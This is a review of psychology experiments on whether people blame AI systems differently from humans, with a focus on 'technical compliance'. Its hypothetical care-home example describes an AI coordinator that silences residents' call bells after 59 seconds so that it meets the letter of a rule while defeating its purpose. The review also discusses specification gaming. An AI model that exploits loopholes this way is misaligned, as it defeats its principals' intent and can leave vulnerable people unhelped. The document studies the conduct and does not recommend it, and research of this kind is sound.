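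This test may not have been sensitive enough. Participants rated each statement separately and could agree with all four. Among those who read about the robot, ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks correlated at .97, so these participants may hardly have noticed the marks. Anyone who took the marks to mean "not really" should have rejected that wording for a human who plainly knew, but there is little sign that people did. A forced choice between "knew" and "had information" would be more informative.

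A more basic limit is that the story told participants what Jarvis knew. Their high ratings show that they accepted this premise for a robot, but not that they would have assumed it without being told. In most cases of technical compliance, observers have to work out from the machine's behaviour what it understood.

Kneer and Stuart's follow-up shows that people don't always accept the premise. Its 347 participants all read about a robot that was aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater. The researchers varied what else the robot could do:

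- A basic robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. It could interact only in limited ways and had no theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel.
- A more capable robot also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could hold a conversation, and formed and tested hypotheses about people's mental states.
- The most advanced robot had all of this and something like emotions. It learned "distress", for example, from having a low battery.

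Participants were much less willing to say that the basic robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it much less. The two more capable robots didn't differ detectably from each other on either rating. Participants thought all three had acted about equally wrongly.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame. Their experiment can't establish that, because the more capable robot differed from the basic one in having both theory of mind and the concepts of pollution and health. Someone could reasonably think that a robot without the concept of health can't know that it is endangering anyone's health, whatever it understands about minds. The result still matters for loopholes, because working out what a speaker meant is the kind of ability the basic robot lacked.

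The follow-up also casts some doubt on the inverse outcome effect. Half its participants read that people fell ill and half read that nobody did, but the two groups did not detectably differ in how much they blamed the robot (p = .418). This may be because the robot in the earlier study knew that the fertilizer polluted the water, while the one in the follow-up knew only of a risk. But an effect that depends on such a small change would be hard to apply to other cases.

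Knowing about a physical danger also differs from knowing what someone wanted. A robot could correctly predict that a fertilizer will reach the groundwater without knowing that the farmer would object. Neither experiment included an instruction, so neither shows whether people would think a robot knew what the person instructing it wanted.

### Programmed, culpable or mistaken

Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, started from encounters in which people said an AI had done something wrong. They wrote nearly identical stories with human wrongdoers and asked participants to judge one version or the other. Participants rated the humans' acts as more wrong and more intentional, and the humans as more blameworthy. A second study found the same thing, and also showing participants the version they weren't rating made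 no significant difference.

Participants' written explanations help show why. They denied that the AI had agency more often than they did for the humans, describing it as programmed and therefore not intending what happened. They saw the humans as highly capable of acting on purpose, and either held them fully responsible or excused what they did as a mistake.

The lower wrongness ratings for AI conflict with Stuart and Kneer's results, possibly because Stuart and Kneer stated outright what the robot knew and said that it could make its own decisions. If real incidents are less clear on these points, people may assume that the machine was just running its program. This would also fit Maninger and Shank's finding that most of the difference in blame was associated with beliefs about what the machine could do and whether it acted intentionally.

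"It misunderstood" excuses an agent that took an instruction the wrong way, but not one that understood it and refused. "It was programmed that way" could excuse both, because a machine that refuses may be doing what its program makes it do. The explanations that Wilson and colleagues collected are mostly about programming, so they suggest that people would blame an AI less than a human for using a loophole, but not that they would blame it less for using a loophole than for refusing.

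### Whether intention counts for less in a machine

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, argue that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They base this on dozens of stories with a human or a machine in the same role, judged by 5,904 Americans in total.

In one set of stories, a tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version. Hidalgo and colleagues put wrongness on a scale from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong), with 0.5 as neutral. When the agent tried to save everyone and failed, people on average judged the politician's choice to be right (below 0.5) and the algorithm's to be wrong (above 0.5). When the agent chose to save half the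 town, people judged the two about equally.

To look for a general pattern, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted the same equation separately to judgments of humans and of machines, using more than 27,000 responses:

$$W = B_1 H + B_2 I + B_3 (H \times I) + \eta + \epsilon$$

$W$ is wrongness, $H$ is how harmful the participant thought the action was, and $I$ is how intentional it seemed. Harm and intention run from 0 to 1. $\eta$ accounts for some participants being generally harsher than others, and $\epsilon$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The table gives the coefficients without the adjustment for individual participants, which changes them only a little.

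| | Harm ($B_1$) | Intention ($B_2$) | Harm × intention ($B_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging humans | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
| Judging machines | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |

For humans, the largest coefficient is for harm multiplied by intention, so harm makes an act look much worse when it also seems intentional. For machines, the largest coefficient is for harm by itself. The negative coefficients for intention mean that a harmless act looks better if the agent meant to do it, which makes sense when the stories include good deeds.

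The equation also shows how much intention still matters for machines. Going from no intention to full intention changes wrongness by $B_2 + B_3 H$. For an act of maximum harm, this is

$$-0.163 + 0.513 = 0.350 \text{ for humans} \qquad -0.168 + 0.303 = 0.135 \text{ for machines}$$

Intention therefore matters about two fifths as much for a machine as for a human, or half as much after adjusting for individual participants. The regression doesn't support Hidalgo's claim, in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that intent is "irrelevant" when people judge machines. The book also reports that the interaction between harm and intention is significant for machines too.

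The same coefficients show where the difference between humans and machines is concentrated. Going from no harm to maximum harm changes wrongness by $B_1 + B_3 I$:

| Added wrongness from maximum harm | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| No intention | 0.182 | 0.345 |
| Full intention | 0.695 | 0.648 |

Hidalgo and colleagues found that unintended harm counts almost twice as much against a machine as against a human, while fully intended harm counts about the same. People also tend to rate a human's act as either very intentional or hardly intentional, and a machine's as something in between. Wilson and colleagues found a similar split in their participants' explanations, which treated humans as either fully responsible or simply mistaken. People can excuse a driver completely for an accident but seem to treat a self-driving car's accident as a defect.

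But if observers think an AI silently chose the convenient reading of an instruction, they are judging an intentional act, so the rows for full intention are the relevant ones. In those rows, harm adds about as much to the judgment of an AI as to the judgment of a human. The claim that people judge machines by outcomes matters most when observers are unsure whether the machine intended anything.

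### How far to trust the outcome rule

Hidalgo and colleagues predict ratings of wrongness from ratings of harm and intention. This relies on an assumption they call "heroic", but all three ratings can change when a machine replaces the human. Participants who think an algorithm acted wrongly may rate its action as more harmful for that reason. In the tsunami story, they rated the algorithm's failed evacuation as more harmful than the politician's, although the same disaster followed. The harm ratings therefore partly reflect how participants judged the agent, not just the outcome.

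The word "intention" is also a problem, because participants judged whether an action was intentional, not whether the agent meant well. The politician and the algorithm both deliberately chose to attempt a full evacuation, yet intention ratings for this story were only around 0.3 to 0.4. Many participants probably thought the question was about the deaths. Someone who tries to save a whole town and fails also gets credit for a good aim, which a person who exploits a loophole usually lacks.

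The equation also predicts wrongness, not blame. Stuart and Kneer found equal wrongness but lower blame for the robot, so a pattern in one measure may not hold for the other.

Stuart and Kneer's experiment is hard to reconcile with the outcome rule. Knowledge affected how wrong participants judged the robot's act to be about as much as it did for the human's act (p = .575 for the difference). If participants judged machines mainly by outcomes, they should also have blamed the robot more when people fell ill, but if anything they blamed it less. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Stuart and Kneer changed the outcome of a single story, whereas Hidalgo and colleagues compared stories that ranged from a misplayed anthem to mass death and used participants' own ratings of harm. A participant could well rate the fertilizer as harmful even when rain washed it away.

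An experiment presented in 2026, Merz and Terrucha's *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, separates intentions from outcomes more directly. It used a "trembling hand" game, in which a player chooses whether to make a fair or an unfair split of money more likely, but chance can still produce the other result. The researchers varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI, whether its intention was good or bad, and whether the outcome was fair. Participants could then punish the decision-maker.

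In Merz and Terrucha's experiment, punishment depended mainly on the outcome, and intentions had only a marginal effect for human decision-makers. When the outcome was unintentional, punishment did not differ significantly between human and AI decision-makers. If this holds up, people punish humans by outcomes too, and the contrast that Hidalgo and colleagues draw may not extend to punishment. Merz and Terrucha call the results preliminary, and their conference abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, so the experiment is weak evidence for now. Punishing an AI in a money game may also have little to do with thinking it is at fault.

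### Three predictions for the same loophole

These findings support different predictions about technical compliance, and one example can show where they differ. Suppose a care home manager tells the night coordinator, who is either a person or an AI, that no resident's call bell may ring for more than a minute. The coordinator is supposed to send a nurse, but instead sets every bell to fall silent after 59 seconds.

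In the harmless version, the only resident who rings wants a glass of water, gives up and goes back to sleep. In the harmful version, she has fallen and lies on the floor until morning. A coordinator who openly refuses tells the manager so, lets the bell ring and sends nobody, so the resident is left in the same position.

Nobody has run this experiment, so what follows is inference and the numbers are invented. Suppose a person gets 30 points of blame for a harmless refusal and 20 for a harmless loophole. In the harmful version, the scores are 70 and 68, because the reduction in blame from using a loophole instead of refusing mostly disappears when the conduct is itself wrong. How an AI's scores would compare depends on what observers believe about it.

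| Blame for the coordinator | Harmless refusal | Harmless loophole | Harmful refusal | Harmful loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 20 | 70 | 68 |
| AI that observers think understood | 30 | 20 | 70 | 68 |
| AI that observers think misunderstood | 30 | 5 | 70 | 17 |
| AI that observers judge only by harm | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If observers think the AI understood that the manager wanted someone to help the residents, they should judge it the same way they judge the person. The agent difference is then zero, and keeping to the letter of the instruction helps the AI exactly as much as it helps the person.

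If people think the AI took the manager to be concerned about noise, the loophole looks like an honest mistake. In the table, a mistake is assumed to earn a quarter of the blame. The AI then gets much less blame than the person for the loophole, but not for refusing, because an agent that refuses evidently knows it was asked to do something. People are therefore more lenient toward technical compliance when it comes from the AI than when it comes from the person, by 25 points against 10 in the harmless version and 53 against 2 in the harmful one.

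If people judge a machine only by the harm it does, they give the AI no credit for keeping to the letter of the instruction. The resident waits just as long whether or not the bell rings, so they blame the AI as much for using the loophole as for refusing, and leniency is zero. If she wanted only a glass of water, they don't blame the AI at all because waiting did her no harm, but they still blame a person somewhat for knowingly defeating the manager's purpose.

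A study that compared only the two harmless loopholes could not show whether observers thought the AI had misunderstood or were judging it by harm alone. The person scores 20 and the AI scores 5 or 0, depending on the explanation, so the gap is similar either way. The refusals separate the two explanations, because people who excuse an AI for misunderstanding should still blame it for refusing.

Observers who say that the AI was just programmed might give it little blame in all four cells, including the harmful refusal. Technical compliance would then barely reduce the AI's blame, as when observers judge by harm alone, but blame would stay low even when the resident was hurt.

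None of the three predictions fits the existing evidence completely. The prediction that people would judge an AI that understood the intent just as they judge a person fits Stuart and Kneer's wrongness ratings but not their blame ratings, so such an AI would probably still get somewhat less blame than the person. The prediction that people would see a misunderstanding has some support from the experiment on odd replies, in which participants chose that explanation far more often for an AI than for a human. The prediction that people would judge by harm alone is the least convincing for a deliberate loophole, because a machine's intention has some weight even in Hidalgo and colleagues' regression.

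Which prediction comes closest could depend on how the AI is described. Many readers would probably assume that a coordinator made up of a timer and a staff list has no idea why bells ring. If another coordinator had discussed the residents' falls with the manager that afternoon, readers would find it much harder to believe that it thought the bells were the problem. Kneer and Stuart's comparison of robots suggests that people would blame the second coordinator more, even if both silenced the bells in the same way.

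## Whether blame passes to the person who gave the instruction or built the system

When an AI does harm after a vague request, people also blame the person who made the request, and they blame a negligent developer heavily. In the closest experiments, though, when the developer was negligent, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. Whether blame seems to pass between parties also depends on whether participants rate each party separately or divide a fixed total among them.

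The care home manager who banned long rings wrote a poor rule. An observer could think both that the coordinator was wrong to silence the bells and that the manager should have said what the rule was for.

### Blame for whoever gave the instruction

In the bank stories, Henry's average blame was 87 when he ordered the hack and still 50 when he asked only for money, without mentioning a crime. Other versions swapped the roles to measure how much blame an AI gets for giving a human the same instructions.

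| Blame for the instructor (0 to 100) | Human instructing an AI | AI instructing a human |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction gave only the goal | 49.73 | 25.90 |
| Instruction named the crime | 86.76 | 57.30 |

People blamed Henry nearly twice as much as the AI for making the same vague request. They may blame an AI less in any role, or they may hold an instructor less responsible when a human, who could have behaved better, carries out the instruction. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the instructor and the executor together.

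Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against a "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will answer for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. Their participants did blame humans, but the worry is partly about who deserves blame, and a survey can't settle that.

None of the stories varied how well Henry worded his request. He left out "legally", which few people would think to add, whereas the manager chose a rule that a silent bell satisfies. Observers would probably blame the manager more than Henry for the wording, but this is a guess. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) describes a related problem in a test of AI agents, although it concerns scoring and not moral blame. Ambiguous airline policies affected 7 of the 50 tasks, and agents lost marks for defensible readings.

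### A negligent developer and an AI in two parts

In their fourth study, which had 160 new participants, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the bank stories. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer knows from security tests that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, but releases it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Henry gives only the goal, the developer fails to run adequate tests.

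Their fifth study, with another 160 people, had no developer and split the AI into two parts. A language model interpreted Henry's request and turned it into steps, and an "agentic tool" took account credentials and transferred the money.

| Blame (0 to 100) | Henry, goal only | AI, goal only | Henry, crime named | AI, crime named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and one AI | 49.73 | 73.75 | 86.76 | 47.47 |
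| Negligent developer added | 36.42 | 68.49 | 87.54 | 49.19 |
| AI split in two (model, then tool) | 28.23 | 69.94, 79.25 | 92.86 | 48.06, 49.68 |

When Henry gave only the goal, adding the developer lowered his blame by 13 points and the AI's by 5. The real effect on Henry may be larger, because participants in the developer version also read that he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. When Henry ordered the crime, the developer's negligence did not reduce his blame.

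Blame for the developer averaged about 80 in both versions. Across the two versions combined, participants blamed the developer more than Henry or the AI, although the developer neither asked for money nor touched the bank.

Adding a developer did not noticeably reduce blame for the AI, as it should have if, as Carro and Lagnado suggest, a developer makes the AI's behaviour look more constrained because someone else's decisions help to explain it. But an explicit order from Henry lowered the AI's blame by 26 points. One possible reason for the difference is that an order explains why the AI robbed a bank, whereas missing safety tests explain only why nobody stopped it. A badly worded instruction should reduce the AI's blame if observers think the wording misled it, because the wording then explains what the AI did. If they think the AI understood the intent and exploited the wording, the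 manager's carelessness is more like the developer's, and the AI's blame may stay about the same.

Splitting the AI reduced Henry's blame from 49.73 to 28.23, a larger drop than adding the developer caused, although nobody in the story had done anything new. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could blame another party without lowering Henry's rating. Carro and Lagnado think that participants spread responsibility over more components, which made Henry seem less important. The longer chain may also have made him seem further from the theft. The result fits poorly with Carro and Lagnado's suggestion that a new human in the story affects only how people judge other humans, because here a second piece of software affected how participants judged Henry.

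Participants in the two later studies were older on average, so the groups weren't strictly comparable. But when Henry ordered the crime, the older groups blamed him at least as much as the younger group did, so they weren't generally more lenient toward him.

In the split version, participants blamed the tool significantly more than the language model when Henry gave only the goal. This matters for technical compliance because the language model interprets the instruction. People apparently put somewhat more blame on the part that carried out a bad interpretation than on the part that produced it. A company that described its product as a model plus tools might therefore reduce the blame its users get for vague requests, without reducing blame for the product.

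### Why separate ratings and fixed shares disagree

Total blame can grow when each party is rated separately. In the goal-only stories, Henry and the AI together received about 123 points. Including the developer raised the total to about 185, so only a small part of the developer's blame can have come from Henry or the AI.

Some studies instead ask participants to divide 100% of the responsibility. If people divided it in proportion to their separate ratings, the share for party $i$ would be

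$$s_i = \frac{B_i}{\sum_j B_j}$$

where $B_i$ is the party's blame rating and the sum covers everyone in the story. The AI's share would then have dropped from about 60% to 37% when the developer appeared, though its rating fell by only 5 points. A study that used shares would report that the developer had taken a great deal of blame off the AI.

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* used both methods, and the results differ in just this way. It tested whether people blame an AI more, and the humans behind it less, when the AI seems to have a mind.

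In Joo's first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind they thought the AI had, including its ability to plan and feel emotions, and divided responsibility between the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on the seven-point mind scale, the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was 3.0 points lower. The programmer's and government's shares didn't change significantly.

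In the second study, an experiment with 163 people, some read about a plain program that either decided which medical workers got COVID-19 vaccines first or censored news. Others read about an AI with a human profile. The vaccine AI, for example, was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and hiking and had a dog. Participants rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The human profile raised the AI's fault by about 0.7 points but didn't significantly change the other parties' ratings, which if anything rose slightly.

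A third study again asked people to divide a fixed total of responsibility, this time with 101 participants and an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar, participants gave it a larger share of the responsibility and the company a smaller one. Both results are weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of .04 and .045. The more usual two-tailed test would put both at about .09.

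Joo calls the company's smaller share "moral scapegoating" but warns that the result depends on how the study measures blame. The warning deserves more weight than the label, because when blame is measured in shares, a larger share for the AI means a smaller one for somebody else, even if nobody thinks any better of them. But that reduction could have fallen on anyone, and in the first study about three quarters of the AI's gain came from the company. People may therefore have some real tendency to reduce the company's blame first. The three studies can't isolate the effect of the method, because they also used different stories, and the second asked about "fault" where the others asked about "responsibility".

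Participants did not see these AI systems as very human. On average, they rated Tony 2.98 out of 7 for having a mind, compared with 2.14 for the plain version. In all three studies, people still blamed the AI less than the company.

The choice between rating blame on separate scales and dividing it into fixed shares could seriously distort a study of loopholes. In an invented example, suppose observers give an AI coordinator 40 points of blame whether it refuses the manager's rule or silences the bells. They give the manager 5 points if the AI refuses, because the refusal isn't his fault, and 40 if it silences the bells, because his rule invited it. On separate scales, the AI's blame is the same in both cases. On fixed shares, it falls from 89% when the AI refuses to 50% when it silences the bells. That drop comes entirely from the extra blame given to the manager, but it could be mistaken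 for great leniency toward technical compliance.

### Reminding people that engineers programmed the machine

The developer in the bank stories had been negligent, whereas Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people judge a machine differently when told only that engineers programmed it. They gave 1,002 American adults a dilemma in which diverting a runaway train in a coal mine saves four miners and kills one. Participants judged a repairman, a repair robot, the same robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers themselves.

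| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Someone has to program any robot, so the note added almost no information. It still reduced the proportion who found the robot's action permissible by 9 points (p = .029) and the proportion who thought it should act by 10 points (p = .008). The comparisons with the repairman are less consistent. Fewer people thought the programmed robot or the engineers should divert the train than thought the repairman should, but neither difference was statistically significant.

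Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first is that programming a robot to sacrifice one person turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which engineers set without the time pressure of an oncoming train. The second is that people may object to handing such decisions to a machine. In their written explanations, 12.4% of participants who judged the programmed robot objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without the note.

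The participants judged what was permissible and what should happen, not who was at fault. Hearing about the engineers could make the act seem worse but the robot less to blame. That would fit the explanations Wilson and colleagues collected, in which people excused AI systems as merely programmed. But no one has measured both judgments in the same experiment.

The result also doesn't apply well to specification gaming. These engineers intended the robot to divert the train, whereas the designers of a system that games its specification didn't want what it did. Chen and Xie didn't say whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data, and they think people might judge an explicit rule more strictly. If so, people would presumably judge designers less strictly when training produced a loophole nobody foresaw.

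### Paying the person who delegated

The studies described so far only asked participants what they thought of an instructor or developer. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), a laboratory study at a German university, participants could raise or lower the earnings of the person who delegated a task. The 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles, and each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide if another participant got a bonus. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm made errors at the same rate as the people in the room, so neither kind of delegate was more reliable.

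Participants could also raise or lower the payment of the person whose choice affected them by up to 40 units (4 euros). They set the amount in advance for every combination of choice and outcome.

| Average payment to the person who chose (units) | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Success, human delegate available | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Success, algorithm available | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Failure, human delegate available | 7.29 | 8.26 |
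| Failure, algorithm available | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm got 4.43 units more than people who had relied on themselves (p = .041). People who had relied on another human got only 0.97 units more, a difference that could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

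This claim needs a direct comparison of the two advantages, which the paper doesn't report. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 2.1 units for the algorithm's advantage and 1.7 for the human's, so the difference between them is

$$(4.43 - 0.97) \pm 1.96\sqrt{2.1^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 3.5 \pm 5.3$$

The interval runs from about −2 to 9 units, so the two kinds of delegation may protect people equally. Delegating to the algorithm also brought 3.22 units more after a success, nearly as much as after a failure, so participants may have been slightly kinder to anyone who used the algorithm, whatever the outcome.

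"Punishment" is also a strong word for these results, because every average payment was positive. Participants who lost a bonus just gave the person responsible a smaller reward. Participants had no way to punish the algorithm and didn't say how much they blamed it, so the study can't show whether blame shifted from the delegator to the machine. An algorithm that gets a puzzle wrong has also made an ordinary mistake rather than exploited the wording of an instruction.

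Participants didn't seem to expect delegating to protect them. Fifty-six percent delegated when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, which suggests they were mostly trying to get the other person the bonus.

### Getting a dishonest result without asking for it

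A person who gives a machine only a goal may know quite well how the machine will reach it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports experiments on this. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a machine that reported for them.

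| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants who wrote rules could cheat only by specifying the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a one. Participants who used the dial could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. The researchers argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't like to see themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

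The 15% figure partly reflects a strict definition of honesty. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest, so anyone who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

When participants in a later die-roll experiment wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't request significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. So using a machine wasn't enough by itself to produce as much cheating as occurred with the dial, and the dial's vagueness seems to have mattered more.

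These experiments measured what instructors do, not how observers judge them, but they suggest that an instructor may want the result a literal-minded machine produces. If someone turns the dial to "maximize profit" and the machine reports ten sixes, the report may defeat the instructor's purpose or serve it perfectly. It is technical compliance only if it defeats that purpose, and an observer who sees only the instruction and the result can't tell whether it did.

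Participants blamed Henry 37 points less when he named only the goal than when he named the crime, but in the first case they had read that he never asked for a crime. If observers give the same benefit of the doubt to everyone who issues a vague instruction, people who want a dishonest result have a good reason not to ask for it explicitly. More suspicious observers might assume that the instructor wanted the cheating all along. They might then blame the machine less, because it would be more like the AI that Henry ordered to rob the bank than the AI that thought of the robbery itself.
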